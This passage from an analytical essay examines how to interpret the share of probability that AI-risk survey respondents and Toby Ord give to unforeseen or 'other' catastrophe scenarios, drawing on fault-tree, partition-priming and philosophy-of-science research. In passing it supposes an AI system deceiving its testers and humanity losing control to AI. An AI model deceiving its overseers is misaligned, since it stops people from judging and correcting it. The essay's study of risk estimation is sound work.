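These shares add up to more than 100% because Ord's rows sum to about 19%, while the total of 1 in 6 is 16.7%. Some of the gap is due to rounding. The rest is there because more than one risk could occur, which makes the chance of at least one catastrophe smaller than the sum of the separate chances. The named "other" risks make up about 11% of the rows' sum, and the unforeseen ones about 18%.

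The match between Ord's 20% for the unforeseen and the survey's 20% for "other scenarios" is a coincidence. Ord's figure is one person's estimate, and he warned that each row could easily be three times too high or too low. If the unforeseen row alone were wrong by up to that much, its share of the total could be anywhere from 8% to 43%.

The two tables also divide the possibilities differently. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained his 10% for AI as a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, times a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. That calculation doesn't depend on a list of scenarios, so it includes ways of losing control that nobody has described. An unforeseen AI scenario would therefore probably belong in Ord's AI row, and his unforeseen row must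 be mainly about other technologies and activities.

Unforeseen natural risks don't need their own row because Ord can put an upper bound on their probability without knowing what they are. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If all natural causes together had posed a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. Nobody can argue this way about technologies that don't exist yet.

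Aird found both residual estimates surprisingly high relative to Ord's others. They are 20 and 33 times as large as the estimate for nuclear war. Only five risks share the 1 in 50, so they average 1 in 250, four times the estimate for nuclear war. One or more of the five must be at least that high. Aird had thought little about these risks before, so he did not claim that the estimates were wrong. He was most confident that dystopian scenarios deserved more attention.

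In a critical review of the book, Fodor (2020) noted that unforeseen and "other" risks made up most of the total beyond AI and engineered pandemics, then focused on AI and pandemics. This is understandable, since a critic can dispute the steps of an argument about pandemics but has little to dispute when a risk has no description.

A commenter on Aird's post argued that if unforeseen risks had a 3% chance of causing extinction, smaller versions that killed a tenth of humanity should be much more frequent, and history does not show them. Another reader replied that people soon notice a risk with frequent small versions, so the risks still unforeseen would mostly be ones that have no small versions. Aird thought the absence of small versions should still lower the estimate somewhat, but he expected the worst surprises to come from new technologies, whose small versions nobody could have seen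 yet. I see no flaw in his point about new technologies, but it makes the 1 in 30 estimate very hard to test.

Ord does not appear to have revised his estimates for "other" or "unforeseen" risks. His February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, covered climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not those two categories. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were heavily rounded and none had moved far. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, an undated podcast episode from The Generalist, he again puts the total risk at roughly one in six.

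Keeping the rows separate helps in deciding how to respond to the risks. Aird suggested that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours might write a profile of each named risk, but for unforeseen risks he could recommend only broad measures, such as research on priorities and better decision-making in institutions. The survey has a single box for both kinds, so its results don't indicate which response is appropriate.

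### Individual and collective unawareness

A scenario that one researcher has worked out but never published is unknown to most of her colleagues. So even if every respondent had a specific scenario in mind, the field as a whole could still be unaware of many of these scenarios.

Ten researchers might each give 20% to "other" and each mean a different unpublished scenario. Each knows her own scenario but not the other nine, so nobody could write out the full list. Each scenario averages only 2% across the group, because nine of the ten researchers have never heard of it. If all ten instead mean the same unpublished scenario, it averages 20%, and a single essay about it would move most of the residual onto the list. A survey would report 20% for "other" in both cases, but free-text comments could distinguish them by showing how often different people described the same scenario.

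Ord's remarks to Wiblin and colleagues concern this collective kind of unawareness. He said that humanity has been building a catalogue of things that could destroy it, and that it found many of them only in the last hundred years. He suggested that somebody plot the discoveries over time, and saw no particular sign that new ones were running out.

A scenario with no public write-up may still be known to the field, however. The survey went to a dozen organisations and some independent researchers, and people in so small a field may well discuss ideas and share drafts in private. Some may also keep a scenario unpublished on purpose. In the discussion below his post, Aird was reluctant to go into detail about engineered pandemics for fear of spreading dangerous information.

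The difference between individual and collective unawareness also affects how the residual should change when a scenario is published. Suppose a researcher gives 25% to "other", including 15 points for a scenario she hasn't published. When she publishes it and the next survey lists it, she moves those 15 points to the new option, and her "other" falls to 10%. A colleague who had never thought of the scenario has learned of a new possibility, and his "other" may reasonably fall, stay the same or rise.

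The appeal to collective unawareness supports the call by Clarke and colleagues for more work on scenarios, but changes what that work should be. Asking 75 people to write up what they already have in mind takes much less effort than searching for dangers nobody has imagined, and it should come first.

On this view, the 20% does not measure what the field is missing. Respondents who had their own scenarios in mind were estimating how likely those scenarios were, which required no opinion about what their colleagues had overlooked. If all 75 respondents had wrongly believed the list was complete, they would have put almost nothing on "other scenarios", even though their collective unawareness would have been greater.

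## The view that the answer format produces the number

Some respondents assign a probability to "other scenarios" because they suspect that the list is incomplete or have an unpublished scenario of their own. Others may put about 20% there only because they see six boxes and feel that each should get something. Psychologists have studied this way of answering since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars and the weather.

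### The car that will not start

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a system could fail. A fault tree begins with the failure, such as a leak from radioactive waste buried in a salt mine, and branches into possible causes, such as a volcanic eruption or somebody drilling into the mine by accident. If the engineer leaves out a branch, the system looks safer than it is.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a branch is missing from a fault tree. The full tree named six causes of a car failing to start (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine trouble, and mischief) and ended with "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later printed the instructions and the average answers.

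College students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many each cause accounted for. Their estimates had to total 100. The instructions included a warning that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility. Respondents to the 2020 AI survey had much the same task.

Two more groups of students saw trees with three of the six causes missing. If they had fully accounted for the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' share to "all other problems". The last row of the table shows how much that option would then have received, based on the answers of the students who saw the full tree.

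| Average share of failures (%) | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | |
| Starting system | 19.5 | | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | |
| Mischief | 5.1 | | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
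| "All other problems" with full allowance for the gap | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

When the starting system, the ignition and mischief were left off the list, 39 percentage points had to be reassigned. The students gave only about 6 of them to "all other problems" and the rest to the causes still listed, so the battery rose from 26% to 43%. In the other group, about 15 of 53 points went to "all other problems".

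Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did better but still gave too little to "all other problems". Thirteen of them saw the full tree and gave that option 6.0%. Sixteen saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and gave it 21.5%. They would have had to give it 44.1% to allow fully for the missing branches. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing points to the catch-all option, while the students who saw the same tree moved 16%. With groups this small, though, the difference may not mean much.

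These comparisons are between groups of people, not with repair records, so they don't show whether the students with the short trees underrated what they couldn't see, those with the full tree overrated causes because the chart named them, or both. In any of these cases, the number beside "all other problems" depended heavily on what somebody else had chosen to list.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a short tree thought it less likely that a car would fail to start. If AI risk surveys work the same way, a short list of scenarios could lower respondents' overall probability of catastrophe as well as their residual. A question that tells respondents to assume a catastrophe would not reveal the effect on the overall probability.

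Fischhoff and colleagues also tested trees with between four and eight branches. Adding detail made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made people consider that cause more important. This matters for any survey that replaces a broad scenario with two narrower ones.

### Forgetting, filing and trust

The students surely knew that cars have ignition systems, so their mistake needs an explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

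One possible explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues illustrate it with causes of death. People wrongly thought that homicide killed more Americans than diabetes or stomach cancer. Two newspapers the researchers examined carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did. On a fault tree, the named causes come to mind without effort, but readers have to think of the others themselves.

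Another possible explanation is that some causes fit more than one category. If a thief drains the petrol tank, the cause could be classed as mischief or as a fuel system problem. Someone whose tree has no branch for mischief may count the theft's probability under the fuel system instead of "all other problems".

The third possible explanation is credibility. The students may have assumed that whoever drew the chart knew about cars and had included the main causes, in which case it would be sensible to give everything else a small number.

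Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible, watched people think of causes, and separately watched them sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to the problem wherever a designer could not remove that ambiguity. Participants had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in "all other problems".

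In the AI survey, availability would favour the five listed scenarios both because they were already the most discussed and because the form named them. Slovic and colleagues describe how discussing a danger can make it seem more probable. Biologists who publicly raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s soon regretted it, because the debate grew heated and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

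The fault-tree results apply most directly to known scenarios left off the list. A respondent might give 15% to a danger that is listed separately, yet think of it only briefly, or not at all, when it falls under "other". The experiments provide less evidence about unforeseen scenarios, because nobody can remind a specialist of a scenario that no one has thought of, as one can easily remind a student of the ignition system.

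### Equal shares

Availability would make "other" too small. Another effect, partition dependence, can make it too small or too large. If a railway form lists signal faults, staff shortages, weather and "other", someone who knows nothing about trains might give each option 25%. If the form merges staff shortages and weather into one option, the same person might give each of the three options 33%, raising their estimate for signal faults only because the form's layout changed.

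Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by dividing probability equally among the options, which is called an ignorance prior, and then adjust the shares toward what they believe, but not far enough.

In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the effect both for separate events and for continuous quantities, where the options are ranges on a scale. The effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but it persisted among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities. Fox and Clemen concluded that availability, ambiguous categories and participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted could not fully explain their results.

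Equal shares cannot fully explain the car results either. The short trees had four options, so an equal share was 25%. If the students had fully allowed for the causes left out of the short trees, one group would have given "all other problems" 46.8% and the other 61.1%. An answer between an equal share and a considered belief should have been above 25%, yet the students gave 14.0% and 22.7%, and the mechanics gave 21.5%. Something else, most likely availability, must have lowered the number further.

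### How well the effect replicates

The sizes of these effects matter as much as their existence, and effects found in older psychology experiments often shrink when researchers repeat the experiments. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich published five studies in which they reworded a question to change how many possibilities readers had in mind. For example, they asked about the same event in two ways. One version asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes (it will or it won't) and an equal share of 50%. The other asked how likely it was that the hottest day next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes and an equal share of 14%.

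Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans recruited online. The study was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Each participant answered all the questions in one of the two wordings.

| Question | Equal share under each wording | Median answer in the replication |
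|---|---|---|
| Sunday the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 23.75% or 15% |
| A sports result | 50% or 14% | 20% or 15% |
| One company's shares doing best of 30 | 50% or 3% | 10% or 5% |
| A weather question covering five of the seven days | 50% or 71% | 60% or 71% |
| A candidate getting a job | 50% or 10% | 70% or 50% |

All the medians moved in the predicted direction, though the evidence for the share-price question was too weak to count. The question about five days is a useful check because the seven-outcome wording should raise the answer there, and it did. The job question is the closest to expert judgement, because participants read part of a letter of recommendation for the candidate before they answered. The wording still moved the median by 20 points.

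The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003. Of Ding and Feldman's eleven comparisons with the original effect sizes, one showed a consistent effect, seven showed a smaller one, and three showed none. This count may slightly overstate the effects, because one of the seven, an average difference on the sports question, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The remaining study offered a choice between a smaller certain payment and a larger uncertain one. In 2003, 23% of participants took the uncertain payment under the wording that made it sound likelier, and 11% under the other wording. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, with no reliable difference. Perhaps wording changes the number people report more than what they would do. One of the two reviewers wanted the article to say more clearly that choices had behaved differently from stated probabilities (comments published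 with Espinosa, 2025, *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*). If that difference is real, a survey that asks only for percentages is especially prone to format effects.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies met the standard they had set in advance. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". The results support the existence of the effect but give reason for caution about its size. Related research is also mixed. Ding and Feldman mention experiments in which people chose sweets from several bowls. One team found that the arrangement affected the choice, and another did not.

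### Support theory

Support theory is the main rival account. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed it in 1994. In this theory people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The probability of A rather than B is

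P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. The central claim is that a broad description has no more support than its parts have together, and usually has less. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid.

Suppose a passenger's support for signal faults is 3, for staff shortages 2 and for "other" 1. "Other" then has a probability of 1/6, or 17%. If the form replaces "other" with "a strike, a ransom attack or any other cause", its support might rise to 2 and its probability to 2/7, or 29%, though both wordings cover the same events. If the form keeps "other" but divides signal faults into broken equipment and operator error, with support of 2 each, the probability of "other" falls to 1/7, or 14%.

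On this account, respondents give a catch-all option less weight because it is the vaguest description on the page. This fits the car experiments well, including the finding that a branch gained importance when the researchers divided it in two. The account also does not depend on the number of boxes, so it explains better than equal shares how "all other problems" could receive less than 25% of the points on a tree with four options.

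Support theory also assumes that the probabilities of an event and its opposite total 100%. Ding and Feldman's data mostly fit this assumption. Their participants estimated both how likely each event was to happen and how likely it was not to, and the two averages totalled close to 100% in every case except the 30-company wording of the share-price question, where they totalled about 93.5%.

The two accounts differ most for a respondent who thinks the list is nearly complete. If she believes that "other" deserves 5% and the form has six options, a pull toward equal shares would raise her answer toward 16.7%. Under support theory, the vagueness of "other" would tend to make her answer too low. Both accounts predict that the probability given to "other" will fall if the researchers divide the listed scenarios into smaller ones.

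### A simple model of the survey answers

In the 2020 survey, "other scenarios" received a mean of 25%. Respondents who spread their points evenly would have given it 16.7%, and availability should have made the figure lower still. Some belief, overlap between the options or other influence must have raised it, which counts against the view that the format alone produced the figure.

A format can still distort a belief without creating it. The simplest model of that distortion is

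reported residual = w/n + (1 − w)q

where n is the number of options, q is the probability the respondent would give to "other" after careful thought, and w is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. If w is 0, the format has no effect. If w is 1, the respondent ignores her beliefs and gives every option the same number. The formula applies more naturally to the survey's mean than to its median. If everyone has the same w, the average answer follows the formula exactly, which need not be true of the middle answer.

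If w = 0.5, a value assumed for illustration, and n = 6, an equal share contributes 0.5 × 16.7, or 8.3 points. The other 16.7 points of the reported 25 must come from 0.5 × q, so q, the probability respondents believed lay outside the list, would be 33%. The answer format would then have lowered the reported figure by a quarter.

Now suppose the researchers split each of the five listed scenarios in two. With ten listed scenarios plus "other", n = 11 and an equal share falls to 9.1%. The respondents' beliefs and the scope of "other" have not changed, but the reported residual becomes 0.5 × 9.1 + 0.5 × 33.3, or about 21%.

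| Pull toward equal shares (w) | Belief implied by a report of 25% with six options | Report of the same belief with eleven options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 28.6% | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| 0.7 | 44.4% | 19.7% |

In every row but the first, the published 25% understates what respondents thought was missing, because 25% is above an equal share and the belief behind it must be even higher. The understatement is smaller if double counting inflated the means. With w = 0.5, the scaled mean of 22% to 24% implies a belief of 27% to 31%.

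Some respondents would have erred in the opposite direction. Someone who thought the five scenarios covered everything (q = 0) would still report 8.3% if her w were 0.5, and her answer would look like a modest allowance for the unknown.

The model also depends on how many possibilities respondents had in mind, which may differ from the number of boxes. Someone who thinks of the three misalignment scenarios as one kind of danger has four possibilities to consider (misalignment, war, misuse and "other"), so an equal share is 25%. The mean for "other" is also 25%, so under this division the model implies a belief of 25%, however strong the pull toward equal shares. But the same pull should have drawn misalignment toward 25%, and the typical respondent gave it 50% in total. Six equal shares would give the three misalignment scenarios 50% together but "other" only about 17%, so neither division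 fits both numbers.

### What longer lists do to the residual

A survey that repeats the question years later will probably have a longer list, because researchers will have described more scenarios. In the model, splitting the listed scenarios to turn six options into eleven lowers the reported residual by w × 7.6 percentage points, or 3.8 points if w = 0.5, whatever the respondents believe. A reader comparing the two surveys would then see "other" fall from 25% to 21% and might conclude that researchers had identified some of the scenarios they were missing.

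Under the same formula, the pull toward equal shares could lower "other" by at most 7.6 points, even if w were 1. It could therefore explain at most about half of a 15-point drop after such a split. Availability or the vagueness of "other" might account for more of the drop, as they seem to have done in the car experiments.

Adding a scenario that really is new can lower the reported probability of "other" by less than it lowers respondents' considered belief. If w is still 0.5, the belief about "other" starts at 33.3%, and the new scenario accounts for 10 of those points, then the considered belief about everything still missing falls to 23.3%. With seven options, respondents report 18.8%, which is only 6.2 points lower than before. The pull toward equal shares halves the effect of the change in belief to 5 points, and the longer list lowers the report by another 1.2.

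If respondents' considered residual instead stays at 33.3% after the discovery, they will report 23.8%, and the survey will wrongly show a fall of about one point.

Growing expertise could have the opposite effect. Fox and Clemen found that the bias weakens with knowledge of the subject. If w fell from 0.5 to 0.3 as the field matured, while the list and the belief stayed the same, the reported probability would rise from 25% to 28.3%. Researchers would seem more worried about the unknown when they had only come to rely more on their own judgement.

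### From cars to AI specialists

A w of 0.5 is probably too high for most of the survey's respondents. In the model, every option receives at least w/n, so a respondent with w = 0.5 would give each of six options at least 8.3%. But 77% of respondents gave at least one option 5% or less. Their w can be at most 0.3, so an average report of 25% would reflect a belief of no more than about 29%. The average differences in Ding and Feldman's replication correspond to w values between roughly 0.04 and 0.47, if each wording made everyone think of the intended number of possibilities.

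This limit applies only to the simplest form of the model. A respondent may dismiss one scenario by giving it 1% and spread the remaining points fairly evenly over the other five. The formula would then give a w near zero, even though the format would have strongly affected her answers.

The nearly equal averages for the five listed scenarios are weak evidence that individual respondents gave them equal shares, because people who strongly favour different scenarios can produce the same averages.

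It is hard to know how far results about cars, Sundays and share prices carry over to human extinction. Mechanics see the causes of breakdowns every week and learn when they have misjudged one. AI risk specialists have never seen an existential catastrophe, so they may know the arguments thoroughly and still have little feedback to correct their percentages. In this respect they are more like the students than the mechanics. The respondents' median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 also suggests this.

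On the other hand, these specialists had chosen to work on the subject, and under the one-hour rule they were supposed to skip scenarios they had barely considered. A student who has never considered why cars fail to start has more reason than they did to fall back on equal shares. Fox and Clemen's experts do not settle the matter, because expertise in decision analysis is not expertise in the events being judged. Ding and Feldman cite a closer study, in which experienced human resources staff chose a more varied set of applicants by gender, nationality or university, depending on which of these the researchers had used to group the candidates. The grouping affected their choices even though this was a familiar kind of decision for them.

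Besides the number of boxes, a format includes the quantity people are asked to estimate. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many people die out of every 100,000 with the condition. Another estimated how many survive for each one who dies. Of the other two groups, one was given the number of people affected and the other the number who died, and each estimated the missing figure. The researchers converted the answers to deaths per 100,000. For diabetes, the groups' averages ranged from 52 to 5,666, and the true figure was 800. Clarke and colleagues asked for the probability of each scenario given a catastrophe. If they had asked how many catastrophes from listed causes to expect for each one from an unlisted cause, the answers might have implied a very different residual.

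## The view that unforeseen scenarios have no single probability

In the simple model of partition dependence, each respondent has a considered probability for "other scenarios", and the answer format distorts it. Some statisticians and philosophers of science doubt that anyone can have such a probability for a scenario nobody has described. If they are right, correcting the 20% in the 2020 survey for every format effect would still not produce a true figure.

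### Why the catch-all hypothesis predicts nothing definite

In philosophy, the catch-all hypothesis is the claim that every theory on a list is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a patient whose symptoms come from some unknown disease. When doctors discover a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis and the catch-all covers less.

The statistician G. A. Barnard raised the basic difficulty in a discussion with L. J. Savage, printed in 1962 and reposted online as *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015). He pointed out that probabilities total 100% only if they cover every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

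An "other" option can address this problem by taking whatever probability is left over, but it is hard to update when new evidence arrives. To update a hypothesis, a person needs its likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose a doctor gives 50% to disease A, 30% to disease B and 20% to a disease nobody has described. An X-ray then shows a shadow that appears in 90% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B. Her new probability for A is

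P(A | shadow) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × x)

where x is the probability of the shadow if the patient has an undescribed disease. She has no way to find x. If it is 0, A rises to 94% and the catch-all drops to nothing. If it is 1, A rises only to 66% and the catch-all goes up to 29%.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), judged the probability of the evidence given the catch-all hypothesis to be completely intractable. The catch-all combines all the hypotheses that nobody takes seriously or has thought of, including the great discoveries of the future. Some of those would make the evidence certain, but the probability needed is an average over all of them, and anyone who tried to work it out would be guessing the future history of science.

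Salmon avoided the problem by comparing theories only with each other. In the X-ray example, A is 15 times as likely as B (0.45 against 0.03) whatever x is, because the term containing x appears in both calculations and cancels. However, A could still be improbable. A survey respondent could use Salmon's method to say how much more likely misalignment is than war, but not to fill in six boxes that total 100.

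The objection matters less for a single survey than for a repeated one. The 2020 respondents did not have to update their estimates. But suppose engineers catch an AI system deceiving its testers before the next survey. A respondent can judge how well that fits with misalignment but not how well it fits with a scenario she has never imagined, so she doesn't know whether her residual should go up or down. The objection also doesn't apply to unlisted scenarios that respondents already know about, since anyone who can describe a scenario can usually work out some of what it predicts.

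Evidence can still favour the catch-all in a rough way. In 1831 the optician David Brewster complained that the wave theory of light could not explain why certain gases block very precise colours of sunlight and leave dark lines in its spectrum. The rival particle theory couldn't explain the lines either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong by then, because the lines were connected with the problems that overthrew classical physics around 1900. When every theory on the list makes the evidence improbable, it is sensible to suspect that one is missing, even if nobody can say how strongly to suspect it.

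### A high probability without a number

Abner Shimony, the philosopher whose term "catchall hypothesis" Salmon adopted, thought the catch-all deserved a good deal of probability. According to Salmon, he reasoned that science is difficult and frustrating, so proposed theories should start with fairly low probabilities and the catch-all with a fairly high one. But *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reports that Shimony also advised against giving the catch-all a number. These two views are in some tension, since a "fairly high" probability rules out 1%.

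Shimony's central rule, which he called the tempering condition, requires that a seriously proposed hypothesis start with enough probability to have a chance of acceptance once the evidence is in. He states it this way in *Vindication*, a reply to his critic Paul Teller, who had objected that "seriously proposed" was vague. Shimony replied that most researchers already have a rough test for it, which is whether the proposal arose in circumstances that have produced good guesses before. He preferred to apply the test broadly, without demanding credentials from the proposer.

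A carefully argued new threat model would pass this test, so it should get more than a token probability. The catch-all is the obvious place to take that probability from. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe how John Earman developed this idea in 1992. In his version, each new theory takes its initial probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the older theories don't change.

Earman was dissatisfied with his own picture, because later theories would get less and less probability. Suppose the well holds 20% and each new scenario takes half of what is left. The first gets 10% and the fifth gets 0.6%, however good the argument for the fifth. He also doubted that drawing from a well describes a scientific revolution, in which the new theory is radically unlike the old ones.

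### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn reply by keeping the catch-all but leaving its probability and likelihood unspecified. They write the probability as τ, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Each listed hypothesis then gets (1 − τ) times the probability it would have if the list were complete. The invented respondent from earlier gave 50% to misalignment, 15% to misuse and 10% to war. Misalignment accounts for two thirds of her listed total of 75%, so under this scheme she would give it 2/3 × (1 − τ).

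Wenmackers and Romeijn's running example is a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She tests five dishes and all are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion under the first hypothesis and about 1 in 3,000 under the second. If she started by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, the second is now 3.2 million times as likely as the first.

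But 1 in 3,000 is still very low, so she considers a new hypothesis, that the test strips were contaminated and would turn positive on anything. Five positives would then be certain, so if all three hypotheses start out equally probable, contamination ends up 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. The old hypotheses keep their ratio to each other, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and she never needs a value for τ.

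Earman's worry also disappears, since nobody can show that the probability left for unforeseen theories is running low if its value is unknown. Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that the worry returns as soon as somebody gives τ a value. They also admit that their framework supports only conditional beliefs, of the form "if the truth is on my list, then it is probably this", and they accept this limitation in order to leave room for new theories.

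Open-minded Bayesianism explains how to reason about the listed scenarios without assigning a probability to the others, but this makes it unsuitable for the 2020 survey. A specialist with τ at 5% and another with τ at 95% could agree on every comparison between the listed scenarios. The framework would not distinguish between them, although the "other scenarios" box was meant to record exactly this difference.

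Wenmackers and Romeijn's version also has a technical flaw. Ordinary Bayesian methods guarantee that, given enough evidence, a person's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis, if it is on their list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee, because people can keep adding false hypotheses made to fit the data after the fact. The inspector, for example, could equally have supposed that her strips turn positive on exactly those five dishes and no others, which also makes the result certain. The proposed repair gives a new hypothesis no advantage for fitting data that people already had when they thought of it. A threat model written the week after an AI accident should likewise get no advantage for fitting that accident.

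### A range in place of a point

A less drastic answer is to give two numbers instead of one. A respondent who gives "other" a lower probability of 5% and an upper probability of 40% is confident that it deserves at least 5% and no more than 40%, but declines to choose a value within that range. The listed scenarios then have ranges too. If misalignment accounts for two thirds of their total probability, its own probability lies between 40% and 63%.

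The statistician Peter Walley worked out rules for such ranges. Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999), in *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, summarise them and test whether people follow them. Someone who knows nothing at all should give every event a range from 0 to 100%. After N observations, n of which were of kind A, the range for the next one being A is

n / (N + s) to (n + s) / (N + s)

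where s expresses how cautious the person is. Walley recommended a value of 1 or at most 2. For a kind nobody has seen yet, or for "anything new", the range runs from 0 to s / (N + s). With s = 2 and eight observations, that is 0 to 20%.

These ranges do not depend on how many options a survey lists, so a person who followed Walley's rules would avoid partition dependence. But nobody has observed an existential catastrophe caused by AI, so N = 0, and the only range the rules allow for "other scenarios" is 0 to 100%. That answer is honest, but a survey full of such answers would be useless.

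Smithson and colleagues gave students bags of marbles of unknown colours. Before any draw, about 60% of one group gave 0 to 100% as the probability of drawing a red marble, and 66% did so for a blue or yellow one. A majority therefore expressed complete ignorance when they could answer with a range.

The answers changed once the students had seen some marbles. After eight draws with no orange marble, 72% of 46 Australian students gave orange a lower probability of zero. In a similar study in Japan, only 16% of 122 students gave zero as the lower probability for "any new colour". To check whether the countries differed, Smithson put both questions to 103 Australians, this time asking about the percentage of marbles in the bag. After four draws, 46% gave zero as their lower percentage for orange and 35% for any new colour. After 16 draws, 61% gave zero for orange and 51% for any new colour.

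Many people therefore allow for a novelty they cannot name, and they allow more for it than for one they can name. This is mild evidence for recognized unawareness, but it is hard to reconcile with the car experiments, in which people gave too little weight to "all other problems". The results may differ because a new colour is easy to imagine, whereas the students with the short fault trees had to think of the ignition system for themselves.

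The widths of the ranges are harder to defend, because the students gave narrower ranges for unseen kinds than for seen ones, while Walley's formula gives both the same width. In the Japanese study, the average width was 38 points for red marbles, which had come up, and 32 for any new colour. Still, most of the ranges were wider than Walley's recommended values of s would produce, so most were not too narrow by his standard.

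Smithson and colleagues found no sign that the partition affected students' lower or upper probabilities when some saw a sample with only two colours and others saw a more varied one. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two later studies in which untrained judges' lower and upper probabilities did depend on the partition, although giving a range is an easy way to avoid that. When the suggested partition conflicted with the correct one, some judges widened their ranges to cover both. Someone unsure whether there were six equally likely options or three might answer "17% to 33%".

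If an AI risk survey asked for ranges instead of single probabilities, the answers would still depend on the survey's format. Ranges might show that some respondents are unsure how to divide the possible outcomes into scenarios, which a single number hides. Wide ranges would need careful interpretation, since they could reflect doubt about the questionnaire as easily as doubt about AI.

Walley's rules also give an oddly low probability of novelty after a run of novelties. If 75 observations in a row have each turned up something new, then with s = 2 the upper probability that the next will be new is 2/77, or 2.6%. Most people would expect another novelty, and researchers in a rival programme try to work out how strongly they should.

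### Predicting novelty from past discoveries

Schipper describes observations only by whether they repeat earlier ones. A person who has never seen any of the objects can assign a probability to "the second object is new and the third repeats the second" because it names no animals, but she cannot assign one to "first a fox, then a badger, then another badger". Once an object has turned up, she can refer to it as "the kind seen first" or "the kind seen second".

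The main assumption is that the order of the observations does not matter, so that "two of the same kind, then a different one" is just as likely as "one kind, then two of another". Schipper justifies this for cases where each observation comes about in much the same way, such as when a funder chooses every project by the same procedure. With some further conditions, the assumption leads to the formula given earlier, in which the chance of novelty after T observations of k kinds is (α × k + θ) / (T + θ).

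The formula corresponds to drawing from an imaginary urn that starts with only a black ball, which stands for novelty and has weight θ. When the person draws a coloured ball, she puts it back and adds a ball of the same colour with weight 1. When she draws the black ball, she puts it back, increases its weight by α, and adds a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α.

Schipper answers the charge that such numbers are meaningless by arguing that bets can reveal them. For example, someone who values money in proportion to its amount might see one object of a first kind and then two of a second. Suppose she would then pay at most 37.5p for a bet that returns £1 if the fourth object is of a new kind, and at most 18.75p for one that returns £1 if it is of the first kind. Only α = 0.25 and θ = 1 fit both prices.

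This answers part of the philosophers' objection. Salmon asked how well an undescribed theory predicts the evidence. The person in Schipper's account doesn't need to answer that, because the only evidence she uses is how often new kinds have appeared. But the account doesn't determine which α she should have. Schipper treats the numbers as subjective beliefs, partly because human history is too short to provide much data on creativity.

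The order assumption is also doubtful for AI risk. More researchers were looking for scenarios in 2020 than in 2016, and they had different AI systems to think about. A burst of new scenarios is stronger evidence of more to come if it follows a long quiet period than if it precedes one, but the formula gives the same result in both cases.

### The Good–Turing estimate

An older method replaces the subjective parameters with a simple count. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. After N observations, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about

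N₁ / N

where N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

This works because each past observation can be treated as if it were the next one. It would have been new to somebody who had seen only the others if and only if its kind appeared once. This is true of N₁ of the N observations, so the next observation should be new with a probability of about N₁/N, provided it comes from the same source as the rest.

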